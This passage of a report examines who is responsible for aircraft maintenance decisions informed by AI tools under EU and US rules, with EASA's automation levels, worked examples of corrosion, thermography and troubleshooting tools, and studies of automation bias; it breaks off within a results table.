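# Responsibility for Aircraft Maintenance Decisions Made with AI Tools

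## Who decides and who signs in aircraft maintenance

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, overhaul, repair and replacement of parts that keeps an aircraft safe to fly during its working life. Before the aircraft flies again, an authorised person signs to certify that the maintenance company has properly carried out a stated set of tasks. European rules call this certification release to service, and US rules call it approval for return to service. Airlines and repair companies now use AI tools, meaning software with a machine-learned model whose output informs a maintenance decision, but a person still signs. To work out who is responsible when such a tool is wrong, one must first know who makes which maintenance decisions and what the signature covers.

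Most of the tools are of three kinds. Timing tools predict when a part will need attention, using sensor data or records of how and where an aircraft has flown. Recording and analysing sensor data for this purpose is called health monitoring. Image tools mark possible damage in the output of non-destructive testing, which covers X-ray, ultrasound, thermography and other methods that leave the part intact. Troubleshooting tools use fault messages and past repairs to suggest which fault a technician should look for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses two maintenance examples in its concept paper on machine learning, corrosion inspections scheduled by usage and damage detection in images. The paper so far covers only tools that assist a person or work in a team with one.

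### Planning and performance

In Europe, a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) decides what maintenance an aircraft needs and when. A maintenance organisation, known as a Part-145 organisation after the annex that governs it, does the work and certifies it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), which has been amended many times, sets out the duties of both.

Point M.A.201 of that regulation makes a licensed airline responsible for the continuing airworthiness of every aircraft it operates. The airline must ensure that no flight takes place unless the aircraft is airworthy, its emergency equipment works or is labelled as not working, its airworthiness certificate is valid, and its maintenance follows the approved programme. The airline must also be approved as a CAMO itself, although airlines in one business group may share a CAMO. For the hands-on work, it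 can either gain its own Part-145 approval or sign a written contract with a company that has one. Under the same point, any person or organisation performing maintenance is responsible for the tasks performed, but an airline that sends its aircraft to an outside hangar remains responsible for the condition of the aircraft.

The aircraft maintenance programme is the legal document that records planning decisions, listing every task and its frequency. The CAMO builds it from the manufacturer's and aviation authority's instructions and periodically reviews it against operating experience. The CAMO may propose longer intervals than the manufacturer recommends if the review data support them. The authority lets a CAMO make many amendments through an agreed internal procedure, called indirect approval, but the regulation requires the authority to directly approve any longer interval for a safety-related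 task.

Suppose a timing tool indicates that an aircraft based in a dry climate could go 30 months between corrosion inspections instead of 24. That output is evidence for a proposal to extend the interval. The continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) decides whether to make the proposal, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept it. Hangar technicians take no part in either decision.

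### One defect from discovery to release

Suppose an airline's maintenance programme calls for an inspection of a fuselage frame. The CAMO orders it as part of a larger check, and the airline flies the aircraft to a contracted maintenance organisation. A technician there finds what looks like a crack beside a fastener hole.

That technician, who must hold a recognised qualification in the particular test method, makes the first decision, which is whether the indication is damage or noise. The technician makes it whether or not an image tool has drawn a box around the spot. This decision is easy to overlook because an indication dismissed here may never reach anyone else.

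Once the crack is on record, the decision moves to certifying staff, the people whom the maintenance organisation authorises to sign the release to service. Under point M.A.403 of the European Commission's regulation, where a Part-145 organisation maintains the aircraft, only certifying staff can decide whether a defect seriously endangers flight safety, which repairs must happen before the next flight and which can wait. They must use maintenance data to make these decisions. The one exception is that a pilot may also apply the minimum equipment list, which shows the items that may be out of action for a flight. No CAMO planner, production manager or software supplier has this power. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025) proposes amending both M.A.201 and M.A.403, so their wording may change.

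The airline ordered only an inspection, and a repair is extra work, so the maintenance organisation has to report the new defect and obtain agreement before it goes further. The United Kingdom kept Part-145 when it left the European Union, and its version of this duty appears in the Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025). The airline can refuse to pay for the repair or ask to postpone it, but it cannot make the certifying staff release an aircraft they know to be dangerous.

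How to repair the crack is also mostly someone else's decision. Under point M.A.304, the organisation must assess the damage and then use repair data from a recognised source, such as data that EASA or an approved design organisation has approved. Point M.A.401 sets the general rule that whoever maintains the aircraft must have access to applicable current maintenance data and use only that data. It includes the authority's requirements, mandatory airworthiness directives, the manufacturer's instructions and a few related documents, which this report calls approved maintenance data. Point 145.A.45 likewise requires maintenance organisations to hold and use current data, and lets them modify an instruction only through a procedure in their own approved manual.

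That list does not include the output of an AI tool. A manufacturer could add it indirectly by writing the use of a particular tool into its instructions. Otherwise, a technician may follow a troubleshooting tool's suggestion about where to look first, but the test that confirms the fault, the damage limits and the repair itself must come from the approved data. This requirement protects against bad advice about how to do a repair, but much less against a tool that misses a crack, because repair instructions apply only after somebody has found damage.

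Technicians then carry out the repair, and a further check follows if an error in the task could directly endanger the flight. Who signs last depends on the type of maintenance. In line maintenance, the lighter work between flights, the certifying staff are licensed engineers close to the job. Base maintenance of a large aircraft, the heavy work in a hangar, has two layers. Support staff with mechanical or avionics licences ensure that the tasks and inspections meet the required standard. A certifying engineer with a category C licence then confirms that the support staff have done so and that the hangar has completed everything the customer required, assesses the effect of any work left undone, and issues the certificate. This engineer may never have looked at the frame or at the image the tool analysed.

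If a maintenance organisation runs out of time for an item, it can still issue the certificate. Under the CAA's guidance, *AMC 145.A.50(e) Certification of maintenance*, the organisation should inform the operator and, if the operator agrees to defer the work, record the details on the certificate. The operator makes the last decision as well as the first, because the same guidance leaves it responsible for ensuring that all required maintenance has been carried out before flight.

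If a crack endangers flight safety, the responsible organisation must also report it to the authority and to the holder of the aircraft's design approval within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. The manufacturer may then revise its instructions, and the CAMO may have to shorten the interval it set.

### What the European certificate attests

Point 145.A.50 sets the conditions for the certificate. *Considerations Related to Forthcoming Changes to EASA Part 145.A.50*, an article by the training company Sofema Aviation Services, quotes the opening of the wording introduced by a 2021 amendment. Under that wording, authorised certifying staff issue the certificate on behalf of the organisation when "that certifying staff has verified" the maintenance ordered. The British text does not specify who verifies the maintenance, but it gives the remaining conditions. The organisation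 must have carried out all the maintenance ordered properly and under its own procedures, taking into account the availability and use of the maintenance data, and there must be no known non-compliance that endangers flight safety.

The release certificate covers only the work that was ordered, so an engineer who certifies a brake change is not certifying the condition of the tail. The standard release statement in the CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance* declares the aircraft ready for release "in respect to that work", and the CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* ties the certificate to the work agreed in the work order or contract.

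The other limit is the word "known". The signature covers known defects outside the work order, so certifying staff who notice a fuel leak while changing a brake cannot ignore it. The signer is not to blame, however, for a defect that nobody had found. AI tools make it harder to decide what counts as known. If a health monitoring system has flagged a pump as likely to fail within 50 hours, it is unclear whether an engineer who saw the alert knows of a non-compliance. The CAA guidance lists significant cracking, corrosion, burning, fluid leaks and overdue airworthiness directives as typical dangers, all of which are present conditions. But its definition also includes anything that "could lead to an unsafe condition", which might cover a confident prediction. A maintenance organisation would do well to state in its procedures what staff must do with such an alert.

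### The American rules

US law reaches a similar result in a different way. Section 43.7, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024), bars everyone except the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from approving an aircraft or part for return to service after maintenance, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover certificated mechanics, holders of an inspection authorisation, repair stations, manufacturers, airlines and, for minor upkeep, some pilots, each within limits. An airline can therefore approve its own aircraft under its operating certificate, whereas a European airline would need a Part-145 approval. Software cannot qualify, because all the exceptions are for people or for organisations with a certificate.

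Section 43.9, *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), makes the signature the approval for return to service "only for the work performed". The record must describe the work, give the date of completion, name the person who did the work if someone else approved it, and carry the approver's signature and certificate details. It need not mention that a tool recommended the work or judged an image to be clean, so later readers may have no way to tell.

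According to FAA (2025) guidance on maintenance records, a person or company that signs the agency's release form for an engine, propeller or component declares that the work met Part 43 and takes responsibility for ensuring that it was done correctly. The guidance does not reduce that responsibility if the signer relied on someone else's advice. It also treats some inspections more broadly than repairs. In private aviation, an inspector who gives an owner a list of discrepancies in effect declares the inspected item airworthy except for those discrepancies. That declaration covers a crack the inspector missed, whereas a signature for an unrelated repair would not.

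Section 43.13 requires a mechanic to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods acceptable to the FAA, and to leave the item in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition. This is looser than the European rule because an "acceptable" method need not come from the manufacturer. That leaves more room to use an AI tool as a method of inspection, if the FAA accepts it. The rules for major repairs on airliners are stricter and require technical data that the FAA has approved.

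Airlines keep their records under Part 121, the rules for scheduled carriers, and their release has a wider scope than the "work performed" sentence alone. As reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations, section 121.709 requires a certification of four things:

- the work met the requirements of the airline's manual;
- an authorised person inspected every item that required inspection and found the work satisfactory;
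- no known condition exists that would make the aircraft unairworthy;
- the aircraft is safe to operate, as far as the work done on it goes.

The last two lines closely match the two European limits, one based on what people know and the other on what work they did.

European and American law differ more sharply on the airline's responsibility. Section 121.363, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, makes the airline "primarily responsible" for both the airworthiness of its aircraft and the performance of maintenance. An airline may hire someone else to do the work, but it keeps both duties. For scheduled maintenance, required inspections and other work where a mistake could endanger the aircraft, Section 121.368 also requires the airline to be directly in charge. Its representative need not watch every task but must be available when a question needs a decision.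 If an outside repair station accepts an AI tool's assessment that a cracked part is sound, European law places responsibility for the task first on the maintenance organisation, and responsibility for the aircraft's airworthiness on the operator. American law places primary, but not sole, responsibility for both on the airline, and the mechanic who signed still answers for the signature. Separate liability rules determine who would pay compensation.

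American rules also protect an individual inspector's judgement. An airline's manual must contain procedures ensuring that only supervisors in the inspection unit, or a manager who oversees both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector on a required inspection. A shift manager who prefers the tool's answer has no authority to substitute it for the inspector's.

### What the signature leaves out

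The timing tool discussed earlier recommended 30 months between corrosion inspections. If the CAMO amends the programme to match and the authority agrees, the frame is no longer on the work order when the aircraft comes in at 24 months. The technicians do everything they were asked to do, and the certifying engineer signs a certificate in which every statement is true, while corrosion that an inspection would have found goes on spreading under the floor.

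The rules on release to service don't catch this error, because it lies in a task that nobody ordered. The duty to catch it falls on those who plan the maintenance. In Europe, the CAMO must keep the programme valid in the light of operating experience, and for airliners somebody must analyse whether the programme works. In the United States, section 121.373 requires each airline to continually analyse how well its inspection and maintenance programmes perform and to correct any deficiency, even if a contractor does the work. Because these duties involve reviewing results over months and across a fleet, they are better suited to detecting a slow drift in a model's predictions than a single bad prediction about one aircraft, which may look like ordinary variation until something breaks.

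"A human signs for it" is a much better answer for some AI tools than for others. An image tool is used in work that ends in a signature, so at least one named person had the opportunity to disagree. A timing tool can leave no one with anything to sign. An engineer may check its prediction against data, but does so in an office, without a part to look at.

### Errors that stay hidden

In his classic report *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (2008), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Alan Hobbs explains that a faulty repair can stay in an aircraft for months or years before it has any effect. A pilot who selects the wrong flap setting, by contrast, usually finds out within minutes. Hobbs also attributes maintenance errors to personal, workplace and organisational factors acting together, so the actions of the last person to touch the part seldom fully explain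 the error.

The best-known case is Japan Airlines Flight 123. The aircraft, a Boeing 747, struck its tail on the runway at Osaka in 1978, and a Boeing repair team spliced the damaged rear pressure bulkhead incorrectly. The aircraft returned to service and flew for seven years. In August 1985 the bulkhead failed in flight and 520 people died.

If an AI tool misses damage and a technician accepts its clean result, the aircraft may fly for months without incident before the damage grows enough to cause a problem. During that time, neither the technician nor the company that trained the model gets any sign of the mistake, because the flights would have been just as uneventful if the tool had been right.

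The organisational causes explain why so much of the regulation concerns working conditions. A European maintenance organisation must plan its staffing and reassess the workload when fewer people turn up than planned. It must provide light good enough for inspection and suspend line maintenance tasks when cold, snow or dust becomes unacceptable. American airlines must have procedures for work interrupted by a shift change. When an investigation finds that a tired technician accepted an AI tool's output at 4 a.m., these duties are a reason to examine the decisions of the people who set the roster and bought the tool.

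Regulators also try to prevent the same mistake from being repeated across systems. For twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a diversion airport, US rules restrict maintenance on two similar critical systems during the same visit, because the same error on both engines could leave the aircraft without power. If the airline cannot avoid such work, it must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person directly supervise a single technician. In either case, a qualified person must test the result. An AI tool creates a similar risk on a larger scale, because one model may read the images for every aircraft in a fleet. If it fails to recognise a type of crack on the first aircraft, it will probably miss it on the others. Sending a different technician to each aircraft gives little protection if they all start from the same model's output.

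## Recommendations, decisions and automatic actions

Technicians' chance of correcting a model's output depends on what the output leaves them to do. Information describes the aircraft, for example by estimating how much corrosion a floor beam has. A recommendation proposes an action, such as inspecting the beam next month. A decision is the choice of one course of action from several, which is close to EASA's definition of decision-making. An automatic action is a step that software carries out itself, such as booking a hangar slot or closing a task in the maintenance records.

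Information and recommendations are often hard to separate. A planner who reads that a beam probably has serious corrosion hardly needs to be advised to have it inspected. The boundary between advice and decision is even harder to draw, because a person may formally make a decision that the tool's output has already determined.

### EASA's levels

EASA's 2024 concept paper classifies AI systems by how the software and its user divide the work. The agency started from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which separated automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing between options and carrying out the choice. EASA then added the user's authority, the ability to make decisions without anyone else's approval. The last column below gives maintenance examples, most of which are not EASA's own.

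| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Estimates corrosion in each area of an aircraft |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | Lists likely faults for a technician to test |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction; the user can check every decision | Full | Books an inspection once a planner has agreed to it |
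| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them; the user can always intervene | Partial | Rearranges the week's inspections while a planner supervises |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Schedules all inspections and alerts a planner to exceptions |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Schedules all inspections with nobody able to intervene |

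Most current maintenance tools fall near the boundary between Levels 1A and 1B. Level 1A covers anything that improves the information a person sees, from sorting it to making predictions. Level 1B begins when the system helps the user choose between courses of action, even if it presents only two options or leaves out other possible ones.

The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear. EASA states in its overview that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a note in the detailed guidance it allows some automatic action there and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. Level 2A includes software that automatically carries out a choice the user has made. A tool that orders a spare part when a technician clicks "agree" could fit either description. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would make this tool 2A.

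Each system has one fixed level, the highest that its full capability reaches. The level helps determine how much evidence a developer must produce, and it does not change with how heavily an inspector relies on the tool during a shift. EASA considers that accountability stays as it is today at Levels 1 and 2 and needs re-examining only at Level 3. That view depends on users actually overseeing the system, which the level alone cannot establish.

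In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a new Level 0 below the three levels in the 2024 paper. It covers software that gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making. Levels 1 to 3 keep their broad meaning. The conference paper does not mention sublevels, but they still seem to be in use. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of the concept paper's proposed third issue, lists 1A to 3B with much the same meanings. EASA (2026) released that issue for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August, so the details may change.

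Many Level 0 background programs will be harmless, but some could hide a problem from the maintenance planner. Suppose a health monitoring program cleans vibration data before passing it to another program that raises alerts. Nobody interacts with the cleaning program, but if it discards a real warning sign as noise, the alert never appears and the planner doesn't know there is a decision to make. Whether the cleaning program has "no link" to decisions depends on whether preventing a decision counts as a link.

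### Predicting corrosion

Airlines currently control corrosion through fleet-wide programmes that set a fixed threshold for the first inspection and fixed intervals for repeats. They occasionally adjust the intervals according to how severe the corrosion was at earlier inspections. In EASA's first maintenance example, a model would instead estimate the risk for each area of each aircraft.

The inputs include where and when the aircraft has flown, the temperature, rainfall and pollutants in those places, and the de-icing agents used on it. They also include its repairs, the kinds of cargo it has carried (EASA suggests seafood as a possible concern) and inspection findings from the rest of the fleet. A model trained on the histories of other aircraft finds patterns in these data and produces a corrosion risk level for particular locations on the aircraft. The user is a maintenance planning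 engineer at the CAMO. The technician who lifts the floor panels may never see the output.

The planner can use it to schedule an inspection earlier after heavy exposure or later after light exposure. An earlier inspection limits the damage, while delaying one saves money and downtime and avoids the damage that technicians can do when they open up a structure. EASA expects the change to increase safety and reduce cost. It considers the ideal time for an inspection to be when airworthiness is not at risk, a finding is likely and repair is still economical.

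EASA first describes the system as level 1B because it helps the planner decide when to inspect. It then suggests that 1A might be enough, since the planner also has to consider hangar space, the aircraft's location, access to the area and other jobs that could share the visit. EASA expects the level to depend on whether the system sends a regular report, perhaps weekly, or a warning when an area crosses a chosen threshold. In its formal justification, EASA classifies the system as 1A because the planner receives no suggestion for action.

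That justification is hard to reconcile with EASA's summary table, which lists a "time to inspect" among the outputs. Giving a date for an inspection amounts to suggesting that it be done then. The argument from complexity is also weak. Hangar space and access affect which week is convenient, but they are not evidence about the condition of the metal. The model's estimate may be the only evidence specific to that aircraft on whether the beam can safely wait. Level 1B is the better classification, and EASA's rule for doubtful cases also supports it.

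EASA suggests that the system could even rise to Level 3A if one could ignore the practical and economic side of planning and let the software schedule inspections with no human involvement at the CAMO. People could still override it by refusing an inspection that it requests or carrying out one that it does not. Refusing is easier in practice, because the planner can see the request on the screen. To add an inspection, the planner has to think of it unprompted, for one area of one aircraft in a whole fleet. Level 3A relies on an alert to bring the user back in, but a risk estimate that is wrongly low produces no alert, so the safeguard would be missing when it is most needed.

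### How far an inspection can slip

The approved maintenance programme limits what a planner can do with a low score. If it requires a corrosion inspection every 24 months, the planner can bring the inspection forward without asking the authority. Extending the interval to 30 months means amending the programme, and the authority must directly approve that amendment if the task is safety-related. If an airworthiness directive requires the inspection, the CAMO cannot relax the requirement by amending its own programme.

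This is the best argument for calling the corrosion model advisory: its score cannot lengthen an interval by itself.

The programme gives less protection within the interval. If the aircraft is in the hangar at 20 months with its floor already open for another job, a cautious planner might add the corrosion inspection while access is easy. A low score from the model gives the planner a reason to leave it until month 24. The inspection would then happen four months later than it otherwise might have, without anyone having to amend or approve anything.

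It is also unclear what exactly the authority would approve. A change from 24 to 30 months across a fleet is a single proposal, and reviewers can compare it with past findings. A model that estimates risk for many areas of every aircraft, and revises its estimates as new data arrive, could generate thousands of dates. An authority could hardly examine each one, so it would probably have to approve the method of setting them, perhaps with a maximum interval that no score could extend. No one outside the CAMO would then review individual postponements. EASA's example leaves this arrangement open.

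Postponing inspections can also remove the evidence that would show that the model is wrong. Inspection findings guide today's intervals and would also feed the model. If the CAMO inspects mainly where scores are high, it will collect many findings from those areas and few from the rest. For example, if the model underestimates corrosion beneath galleys, technicians will open those areas less often, so few findings will contradict the low scores and the error can persist. The CAMO could guard against this by continuing to inspect a sample of low-scoring areas at the old interval, although it would give up some of the savings.

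### Marking damage in thermographic images

EASA's other maintenance example is the use of thermography to find damage. A technician typically warms the part and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Trapped water in a honeycomb panel and separations between composite layers both show up in the image because they hold and conduct heat differently from sound material.

The proposed system would run on portable test equipment at the aircraft. It would highlight areas of interest on the infrared image and give the type and severity of any damage. It could also recognise which part of the aircraft the image shows and bring up previous repairs, modifications and the allowable damage size, which inspectors now look up in handbooks. Unlike the planner in the corrosion example, the inspector using the system has the part within reach.

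Each version of the system would work only on the structures, materials and defects it was trained on. EASA compares this with human inspectors, who also qualify only for certain methods and structures. It compares training the model with calibrating ordinary test equipment, for which the aircraft manufacturer defines test pieces with artificial defects. The maintenance organisation would train the model on a data set defined by the manufacturer, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly. European rules already let an organisation replace the equipment a manufacturer specifies with a verified equivalent, if it can demonstrate the equivalence to the authority. An organisation could therefore use an image tool in approved work without a change to the manufacturer's instructions.

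The comparison with calibration has a weakness because the procedure, taken literally, tests the model on samples it was trained on. Detecting a reference defect demonstrates a conventional ultrasonic probe's sensitivity, but a model may detect it only because it was fitted to the reference images. The same EASA paper defines test data as independent of training data, and an organisation that follows the calibration procedure would need to apply that definition too.

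EASA rates the system 1B. It supports the inspector in choosing between three conclusions:

- the structure is free of defects;
- it contains only allowable damage;
- it needs a deeper inspection or a repair before the aircraft returns to service.

The inspector makes the final decision and signs off the inspection. EASA considers higher levels technically possible, but they would require changes to the regulations and current maintenance philosophy.

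AI tools are expected to make inspections more consistent, because much maintenance happens at night, when attention suffers, and a model performs the same way at any hour. But EASA also warns that inspectors may become complacent and check less thoroughly because they trust the system. If the tool classifies a detail as harmless, an inspector may lean towards the same conclusion. A mistake can be serious, since many inspections exist to find damage before it grows large enough to cause a catastrophic failure. EASA says that as long as a person makes the final decision, these risks combine with human factors that existing safety management systems already address.

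That response is a little too reassuring, because safety management relies heavily on people reporting what went wrong, and an inspector who does not know that the tool missed something cannot report it.

### Alerts and silent results

EASA's warning concerns a result of "no defect", which is harder to supervise than a mark on an image. Suppose an inspector has 1,000 images, of which 20 show damage. The tool marks 18 of the damaged images and 50 sound ones. The inspector examines the 68 marked images, confirms 18 and rejects 50. The two missed defects are among the 932 unmarked images. To find them, the inspector would have to examine nearly the whole set, which is the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

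The inspector's experience of the tool would also be misleading. The tool misses a tenth of the damage, but the only mistakes that come to light are false alarms, so it looks overcautious.

The same is true of corrosion scores. After a high score, somebody opens the structure and finds out whether the model was right, but after a low score the aircraft keeps flying. People have a reason to check an alert, even if they are sometimes busy and dismiss it, but they have no reason to check a clean image or a low score. Postponing an inspection also removes an occasion when somebody would have looked anyway.

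Conventional inspection has silent errors too. Inspectors miss cracks without any help from software, and older test equipment gives no signal when a flaw is below its detection limit. But an inspector who misses a crack unaided has at least looked for it, whereas a clean result from a tool can take the place of looking. Fixed intervals are crude and sometimes wasteful, but they have a similar advantage, because the inspection happens regardless of what anyone believes about the metal's condition.

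Whether the tool advises or decides therefore depends on how a hangar uses it. If the work instructions require the inspector to examine every image before seeing the tool's marks, a clean result is a second opinion. If the inspector examines only marked images, the tool has in effect decided about all the others, even though a person signs for the inspection. Both arrangements count as Level 1B. But EASA asks developers to document how the user and the system divide their tasks, and that document would be the natural place to state what happens to unmarked images.

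In more recent guidance, EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that they ask which decisions or actions a system may influence and whether the expected human role is realistic. For a tool that produces mostly clean results, a realistic role has to include time to look at things the tool has not marked.

### Language-model assistants in troubleshooting

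Troubleshooting adds a difficulty because the technician often does not know how many possible causes there are. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists troubleshooting support and visual inspection support as uses of AI in aircraft maintenance. Developers can build troubleshooting support with a large language model, software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and generates text in reply to a question. EASA's 2024 paper left these models to later guidance, and the proposed third issue covers them, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

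An assistant of this kind might retrieve passages from the maintenance manual that match a technician's question, which is Level 1A if it only organises information. It might also rank the likely faults, which is Level 1B because the ranking helps the technician choose what to test. An assistant that did both would be Level 1B, since the highest level applies to the whole system.

Suppose a pilot reports that the air supply from one engine has shut off twice during climb. The technician types in the symptom, and the AI assistant lists a valve, a temperature sensor and a controller as possible causes. The real cause is a small leak in a pressure line, which is not on the list.

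The technician tests the valve using the approved maintenance data and finds nothing wrong. The sensor and the controller also pass. The checks have worked so far, because each incorrect entry on the list prompted a test that exposed the error. But the fault in the pressure line is missing from the list, so, as with the unmarked crack, no entry prompts a test for it. The approved procedure for testing a valve can rule out the valve, but it doesn't show that something else needs checking.

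A good technician will eventually look for causes that aren't on the list, if the schedule allows. This is less likely when the fault is intermittent. If the technician replaces the sensor as a precaution, the system will probably work normally on the ground, as it did before the replacement, and the job will look finished until the fault returns on the next climb.

The order of the list matters even when the list is complete. A technician with an hour before departure may have time for two tests, and the ranking largely determines which two. If the assistant bases its ranking on past repairs, it may repeat old mistakes, because repair records show which parts technicians replaced, and some of those parts were probably sound. A part that technicians often replace on suspicion could rank first for that reason alone.

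Retrieval also limits what the technician sees, though less obviously. Someone who pages through a manual chapter may come across a warning, an alternative procedure or a note that restricts a test to certain aircraft, all of which may be missing from the three paragraphs a tool retrieves. The selection can be wrong even when every word on the screen comes from approved data. If the assistant paraphrases the manual, its wording is no longer approved data, and the technician has to open the original before doing the work.

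Manuals narrow the options too. Manufacturers publish fault isolation procedures that take a technician through likely causes in order, and an experienced colleague can do much the same from memory. But every technician using the same revision of a manual sees the same procedure, so they can compare experiences and ask the manufacturer to correct an omission. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. For example, a technician who mentions suspecting a valve may get back a list of valve faults.

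Developers sometimes rely on expert review to address this kind of concern. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a language-model assistant that uses aviation incident reports to suggest hazards to safety analysts. Its developers class it as Level 1A because the model makes no decisions and experts review every output before it enters any document relevant to certification. HaGen is not a maintenance tool, but the same reasoning applies to maintenance tools. Expert review is a strong defence against a bad suggestion, but a much weaker one against a hazard that the model never suggested, since the experts have no output to review.

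EASA classifies a system as 1B rather than 1A if it supports a choice, so a ranked list of faults is 1B even if the technician questions every entry. A 1B system may show only some of the options, so an assistant that lists all eleven known causes of a fault and one that lists three are both 1B. Designers can make this difference visible by displaying "3 of 11 causes in the manual" with a link to the rest, so that a technician whose first three tests find nothing knows where to look next.

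## Complacency, automation bias and reluctance to use tools

An inspector who never opens images the AI tool has left unmarked may be careless, short of time or following the work instructions. Psychologists have studied this kind of behaviour since the early 1990s, mostly by giving students or pilots a simulated flying task and an automated aid that sometimes fails. Their participants did not maintain aircraft, but the experimenters knew every time the aid was wrong, something maintenance staff seldom know.

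### Names for the errors

Automation bias means relying on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to what researchers call omission and commission errors. The table lists them with related terms that people often use interchangeably.

| Term | Meaning | Maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants | An inspector stops sampling unmarked images after a quiet month, although the tool misses one defect in ten |
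| Error of omission | Failing to act because the tool gave no warning | A planner sees no alert for a pump and never opens the vibration trend, which shows it wearing out |
| Error of commission | Acting on wrong output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence | A technician replaces the valve that a troubleshooting tool named, although the valve has just passed its test |
| Over-reliance | Accepting output that is wrong and that the user could have found to be wrong | An inspector accepts a clean result for a panel whose raw image plainly shows a separation |
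| Disuse | Ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped | After a run of false vibration warnings, a crew dismisses the next one, which is real |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Doing less because someone or something else seems to share the duty | An inspector looks quickly because a colleague will look again, and the colleague does the same |

Complacency is about how much someone checks a tool's results over time, while over-reliance is about whether they accept a particular wrong result. A complacent inspector may go for years without accepting a wrong result because the tool happens to be right, and a careful inspector who regularly checks a sensible share of the images the tool left unmarked may still accept a wrong result that a closer look would have caught.

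*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Those definitions suit a laboratory, where the researcher knows the right answer. When an employer or a court decides who is responsible, it also matters whether the user could have found the mistake. If a separation is too deep for the infrared camera to detect, an inspector who accepts the tool's clean result has not over-relied on it, because the raw image doesn't show the separation either.

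### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effects of complacency, which pilots and accident investigators were already discussing. Forty volunteers each completed four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, they kept a marker on a moving target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch themselves.

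An automated routine detected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some volunteers and 56.25% throughout for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed when its rate was constant, and about 82% when its rate alternated. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. It mattered little whether the constant rate was high or low, which is surprising because a routine that misses nearly half of all malfunctions needs close monitoring.

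In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People therefore did the task badly only when they had other things to do at the same time.

An image tool with a fixed model is likely to resemble the constant condition, because its performance on a given structure stays much the same from week to week. Making its performance vary probably wouldn't keep inspectors alert, because they seldom learn of a missed crack, whereas the volunteers could see a missed malfunction on the gauges. Failures also occurred several times an hour in the simulation, while an inspector may go months without encountering one.

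### Competing demands on attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, a person has to neglect something for a while. The automated task is the obvious choice because it seems able to run unattended, so the person turns to work that would visibly go wrong if neglected.

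Experience then strengthens the habit. If the person checks less and nothing bad appears to happen, checking less seems safe, so they check less again next time. A tool whose reliability doesn't vary encourages this because it gives them no reason to doubt it. Noticing a failure can break the cycle, at least for a time, but the cycle could run for years if missed damage stays hidden.

People who have read a tool's answer may skip the other evidence, or look at it without taking it in. For example, an inspector who has read "no defect" could open the raw image and miss a faint line they would otherwise have noticed. A record that the inspector opened the image does not rule this out.

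The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it, although one experiment described below suggests that a particular kind of training reduces it.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI images, a task similar to non-destructive testing. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with an AI tool, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

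### Decisions with and without an aid

People might miss a gauge because they are inattentive with or without automation, rather than because they rely on an aid. To separate these explanations, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people with and without an automated aid responded to the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes a matching experiment in detail.

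Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

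The monitor was right on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no message on six and a wrong instruction on the other six.

| Average result per person | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
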